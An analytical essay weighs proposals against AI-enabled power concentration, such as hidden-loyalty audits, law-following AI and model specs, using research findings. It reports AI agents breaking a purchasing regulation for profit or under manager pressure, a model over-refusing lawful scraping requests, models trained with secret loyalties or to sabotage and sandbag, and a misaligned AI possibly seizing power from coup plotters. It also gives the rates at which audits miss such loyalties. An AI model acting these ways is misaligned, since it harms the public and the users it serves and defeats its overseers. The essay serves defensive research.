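80,000 Hours lists ten proposals for reducing the risk of AI power concentration, from auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties to building data centres in more democracies. Anyone who claims that nothing can be done has to explain what is wrong with these proposals. AI companies could carry out some of them on their own, while others need the agreement of a legislature or an army. Most would probably reduce the risk if everyone complied, but it is less clear whether they would work against people trying to evade them, or whether those people could simply abolish them.

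### Audits for hidden loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if someone has made it advance a particular person's or group's interests without telling the people who use or oversee it. 80,000 Hours worries that such systems could pass the loyalty on to later generations of AI, until secretly loyal systems are running military equipment. Auditors look for such hidden aims before a company releases a system. If they find one, they can stop the plot, and the fear of exposure may deter some people from trying.

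*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these loyalties can escape audits that only test a model from outside. It also reports that a leading model in public use systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

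Researchers test audits with games in which one team gives a model a hidden aim and other teams try to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran. Several teams found the aim, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. An outside auditor may therefore depend on training data that only the company under suspicion can provide.

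Human audits take a lot of skilled labour, so Anthropic built an AI agent to do some of the work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent won the same game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many agents. The researchers used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on unfamiliar models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool. With that tool it succeeded in about 87% of attempts on the easiest group of models, but on the hardest group the extra tools barely helped. The test was also easier than a real audit, because the investigator had been told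 that each model was hiding something and could submit ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success.

Repeating an audit helps less when some loyalties are harder to find than others. If every audit had an independent 58% chance of finding a loyalty, three audits would find it 93% of the time. But suppose half of all loyalties are easy to find, with a 90% chance per audit, and half are hard, with a 26% chance. The average is still 58%, but three audits now find only 80% of all loyalties and 60% of the hard ones, which a competent plotter would choose.

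Auditors did best when a person worked alongside the AI. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher at Anthropic had two hours to judge five models, three of which colleagues had trained to sabotage the company. With the help of an automated agent, the researcher judged all five correctly. The agent's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this got lost in a summary of thousands of test conversations, and the researcher found it by reading the most suspicious conversations. This was an easy case because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

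*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, also concludes that humans are still the best detectors. It covered only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a reliable detection rate. If audits still depend on skilled people, training more of them should help, which is a modest reason to think this part of the problem is tractable.

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 before releasing them, so at least one leading company has adopted the practice. But a company that audits itself can stop doing so, and an executive who had ordered a secret loyalty built into a model might be able to choose the auditors. Outside auditors would be harder to control if a law guaranteed their access to models and training data.

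### AI that refuses illegal orders

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law should require this, especially for AI that does government work. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its employer whenever the benefit outweighs the risk. An effective henchman may still obey most laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. Some past coups failed because soldiers and officials refused orders. Replacing these people with AI henchmen would remove that check, while law-following systems might preserve it.

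O'Keefe and colleagues would require anyone who wants to use an AI agent in a high-stakes role to show beforehand that it follows the law. Fines and lawsuits after the event are a weak deterrent in government, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state. They leave open which laws an agent should follow, but consider the central parts of criminal and constitutional law much more important than niche regulations.

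AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, according to the article. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how well such instructions work by using twelve models as purchasing assistants at a simulated company. Their instructions included a state regulation requiring purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. For an order of toner cartridges, the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

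When the researchers stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. The researchers then added that the fine was $2,400 and that an inspection was unlikely. The fine was no larger than the saving from breaking the rule, so breaking it saved money on average unless an inspection was certain. Five models still always obeyed, but two often behaved much as a henchman would. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed only 34% of the time and Gemma 4 31B only 48%.

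Across all the experiments, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Pressure from managers also caused large failures, which is worrying because the people attempting a coup may be the ones giving the orders. The models mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so an inspector who could read that reasoning would have had a good chance of noticing the violations. Ten of the twelve models were openly available systems that companies might adapt, so the most capable systems may behave differently.

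In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six AI agents to copy the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that forbid automated copying. When the request was plain, five of the six almost never complied with the ban. When it included the website's rules and a strong legal warning, compliance rose to about 86% for the two most compliant agents but only 14% for the least compliant. Human participants complied at similar rates, so the experiment is poor evidence of how an agent would respond to an order to arrest members of a parliament.

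The same study illustrates the opposite problem. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to ignore a website's terms, it refused in 99.7% of cases where copying was forbidden, but also in 98.5% of cases with no explicit ban. If an AI system refuses lawful requests this often, its users have a good excuse to remove the safeguard.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) measures how readily AI agents break EU law while carrying out ordinary requests, but it does not yet cover tasks with several connected steps. Better tests would be useful because a seizure of power could consist of many steps that each look harmless. Interest in law-following AI is also growing. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), the workshop attracted more than forty scholars. That is more than the 30 people this report assumes work on AI power concentration, though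 many of the scholars presumably have other specialities.

Even an AI system that follows the law perfectly has two limitations. Leaders who already control a legislature may be able to change the law before they use AI to enforce it. A company can also become dominant without breaking any law, so this approach protects much more against coups than against economic dominance.

### Published rules and company security

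Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, known as model specs. A spec could forbid a model from helping anyone seize power, even by legal means. 80,000 Hours suggests searching these documents for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Publishing specs also lets customers, journalists and regulators object if a company openly makes its models loyal to one person. Kwon and colleagues think such pressure might deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones need technical defences.

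A published rule changes nothing unless training makes the model follow it. In the purchasing experiment, models usually cited the regulation while breaking it. A company can also rewrite its own spec, although deleting a ban on seizing power would be a warning to anyone paying attention.

Better security inside AI companies limits who can alter a model or use many copies of it, which makes it harder for a spy or rogue employee to insert a secret loyalty. Military systems need similar protection. 80,000 Hours fears that a country with a strong advantage in cyberattacks could disable or take over many of them at once.

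Security mostly stops people who lack authority, whereas a chief executive may already have it. Requiring several people to approve important changes would help, as long as the executive cannot replace them all. Security can also conflict with transparency, because companies may struggle to tell outsiders what their systems can do without leaking sensitive details. But companies can test their security by staging break-ins, which gives them much quicker feedback than a new law would.

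### Laws, contracts and shared access

Other proposals would divide power over AI between institutions or make abuses easier to notice.

| Lever | Who has to act | How it reduces the risk | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms between developers and governments | Both parties | Neither side gains too much influence over the most capable AI | The parties, by renegotiating |
| Sharing the best AI with legislatures, auditors and others | AI companies, or governments that compel them | Overseers have AI as capable as that of the people they oversee | Companies, by withholding the next model |
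| Data centres in democracies outside the United States | AI companies and host governments | More countries have the computing power to run AI | Owners or host governments, by closing them |
| Transparency rules | Legislatures | Outsiders notice a growing lead or suspicious behaviour | A later legislature, or a government that imposes secrecy |
| Whistleblower protection | Legislatures | Employees can report a plot at less personal risk | A later legislature, or officials who don't enforce it |
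| Limits on military AI | Legislatures and armed forces | Systems obey the law instead of one leader | Commanders who control deployment |

Governments have adopted some rules for AI. Okamoto and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act includes requirements for human oversight, while a framework from the American standards agency NIST is voluntary. Campaigners have also helped pass AI safety laws in America. So AI laws can be passed, but their passage is not evidence that they work against a power grab. Evidence of that would be a plot that a law had exposed or prevented.

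Okamoto and colleagues also think that existing frameworks wrongly assume an AI agent's constraints stay fixed after deployment. In their experiment, a manager's message could change whether the agent obeyed the law. If regulators test a military system once and then approve it for years, they may learn little about what it will do when a general pressures it.

The best indirect evidence that institutional safeguards work is that mature democracies almost never have coups. Their courts, legislatures and professional armies are presumably part of the reason. But these institutions developed when plotters needed many people to cooperate, and AI could remove that need.

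Automation might weaken whistleblower protection even if nobody repeals it. Suppose each employee who knows about a plot has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. If 50 employees know, there is a 92% chance that at least one reports it. If AI systems do most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 23%. Better legal protection would raise the 5%, but it wouldn't increase the number of employees who know. AI systems might report crimes themselves if they were trained to do so and properly protected, though whoever controls their training could prevent that.

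Sharing access has a more serious drawback. In a discussion of 80,000 Hours' profile, one commenter argued that widely available superintelligent AI would let terrorists design cheap and extremely destructive weapons. Defences might not keep up with every possible weapon, and deterrence works poorly against thousands of groups. The commenter concluded that a few governments will have to restrict the most powerful models, which itself concentrates some power, and that the important task is to widen political control over those models.

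Hadshar agreed that some concentration is probably necessary but was unsure how much. The profile recommends sharing capabilities widely only when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted institutions. If Congress and independent auditors have access to a dangerous model, they can check how the executive branch uses it without it being available to everyone. This compromise is sensible, but it works only if the executive branch continues to allow that access.

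### If one developer gets far ahead

The case for intractability is that every measure so far needs somebody strong enough to enforce it, and AI might leave nobody with that strength. A company whose AI systems improve themselves could get so far ahead that outside auditors no longer understand what those systems are doing. If AI has also replaced most workers, people can't resist by going on strike, and the government may depend on AI companies for tax revenue. The company's leaders, or officials who have taken control of it, could then remove whatever restraints remain.

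Restraints may also fail without anyone openly removing them. 80,000 Hours' profile imagines an American company called Apex that holds three of the nine seats on a government council overseeing AI and supplies the AI systems that advise the council. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The overseers still have their legal powers, but they rely on the company for advice on when to use them.

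Wealth alone would probably take longer to produce this result. Today no company earns as much as 1% of the world's output. Suppose one reaches 1% and then doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows at 3%. It would match the rest of the world after about 7 years and have 99% of total output after about 14. Governments would have several years to tax it, regulate it or break it up. A company that could seize power through a sudden advantage in strategy, persuasion or weapons would not need those years of growth.

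80,000 Hours replies that most people in power also stand to lose. Unlike most citizens, rival companies, generals, legislators and foreign governments have the means to resist. They could agree on inspections and on severe penalties for anyone who breaks the agreement.

This reply works best before anyone has a decisive lead. Once the outcome looks settled, an official may do better by joining the winners than by opposing them. Powerful people also have to notice the danger while they can still act, and each may hope to be on the winning side. So their shared interest is mainly a reason to build safeguards early.

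A decisive lead may never appear, because the most important AI abilities could have a fairly low ceiling, or the cycle of AI improving AI could stall and let competitors catch up. People who want power may also hesitate to use AI for a coup if they fear that the AI would turn on them. If there is a 50% chance that one developer gains an unstoppable lead whatever anyone does, the value of the safeguards halves. Under logarithmic returns, that reduction is much too small to offset a thirtyfold difference in headcount.

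A sceptic can answer that safeguards may be unnecessary if no developer gets far ahead, because competition might keep power dispersed anyway. Safeguards would then make a difference only where someone has enough of a lead to attempt a power grab but not enough to ignore everyone else. Those cases are plausible, especially for coups, but if they make up only 3% of the possibilities, even very good safeguards would rarely change the outcome.

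One proposal is to prevent a decisive lead from appearing. In the same discussion, a commenter wanted to ban superintelligent AI as a stopgap until people know how to make it safe, and complained that 80,000 Hours had not considered this. Hadshar replied that AI might enable dangerous concentrations of power before it becomes superintelligent, so a ban might have to cover artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and perhaps require a halt to AI development pretty soon. The commenter thought a ban on superintelligence would have to cover something like general intelligence anyway, because that could quickly lead to superintelligence.

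A ban would address the structural argument more directly than audits or transparency would, and would also reduce the risk from misaligned AI. But governments would have to agree to it, inspect one another's computing facilities and act against anyone who cheated. Any major government could undo it by withdrawing or building AI in secret. An agency strong enough to enforce a ban worldwide would itself hold a lot of power, and it could become the danger it was meant to prevent if it kept the most advanced AI for its own use.

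### Safeguards that backfire

Some work on power concentration could increase the risk by provoking opponents to organise. 80,000 Hours also worries that research on how small groups could seize power may give ambitious people ideas, and that people who think their rivals are preparing to seize power may try to do it first.

Government oversight of AI companies could increase the total risk of a power grab by moving power from companies to officials. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a power grab by a company and a separate 2% chance of one by government officials. Strict oversight halves the first chance but raises the second to 3.5%, because officials now control the company's best systems. The total rises from 4% to 4.5%. Oversight shared by a legislature, a court and independent auditors would be less likely to have this effect than oversight by the executive branch alone.

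Publicity is a different problem because its harms may not diminish as the field grows. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so each extra person adds less benefit than the last but the same amount of harm. If an extra person does a tenth as much harm as good when the field has 30 people, harm and benefit are equal at 300 people, and each further person does more harm than good. If the harm starts at a third of the benefit, the limit is 90 people. The tenfold growth that a Coefficient Giving staff member hoped for would be the right target in the first case but far too much in the second.

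These limits depend on what the newcomers do. 80,000 Hours recommends work that power-seekers would find hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency measures, over detailed studies of how a power grab might succeed. It also prefers less adversarial terms, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". But its own profile describes several routes to a coup, so it evidently thinks some public explanation is worth the risk. That seems right, since legislators are unlikely to support safeguards against a danger nobody has described to them.

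### Work that also reduces misalignment

Audits, company security, transparency rules and whistleblower protection help against misalignment as well as power concentration. O'Keefe and colleagues present law-following AI as a form of alignment that is attractive in a democracy because elected legislatures chose the laws. Contract terms, shared access and limits on who commands military AI are aimed more specifically at power concentration.

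Preventing coups may also reduce the risk of an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who use AI to seize power would have to trust it with enormous responsibility, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power from them. If so, estimates of how much preventing coups matters should include some of the harm from misalignment.

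Alignment research that only makes AI more obedient could increase the risk of power concentration by making coups easier. At present, someone planning a coup has to worry that the AI will not do what it is told. More reliable AI would remove that worry, unless developers also trained it to refuse such orders. Research on audits or lawful behaviour would make both misalignment and power concentration less likely.

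Shared work also makes the headcounts harder to compare. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people working on misalignment do work that is equally useful against power concentration. Power concentration then effectively has 230 people working on it instead of 30. With logarithmic returns, this reduces the advantage of joining the smaller field from a factor of 33 to a factor of 4.3. With square-root returns, the advantage falls from a factor of 5.8 to 2.1.

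The interventions with the most experimental evidence are largely ones that misalignment researchers already work on, while the more neglected institutional interventions have much less evidence. A sceptic could therefore accept that audits are tractable and still doubt that power concentration needs many specialists of its own, which is a better argument than claiming that nothing can be done.

Even audits still need specialist work. A loyalty planted in an AI model has a beneficiary, and Kwon and colleagues think this gives defenders something specific to look for, which ordinary misalignment does not. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists measuring how well existing defences work against such loyalties as research still to be done. A general-purpose auditor might never do that research, or might do it only after the first serious case.

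People who can do work that helps with both misalignment and power concentration do not need to settle which problem is more tractable. If an auditing job does as much against misalignment as any other misalignment job they could take, its effect on power concentration is a bonus, even if the sceptic is right that the effect is small. Separate estimates of tractability matter much more to someone who would draft contract terms or campaign for shared access, because almost all the value of those jobs depends on whether people can do something about power concentration.
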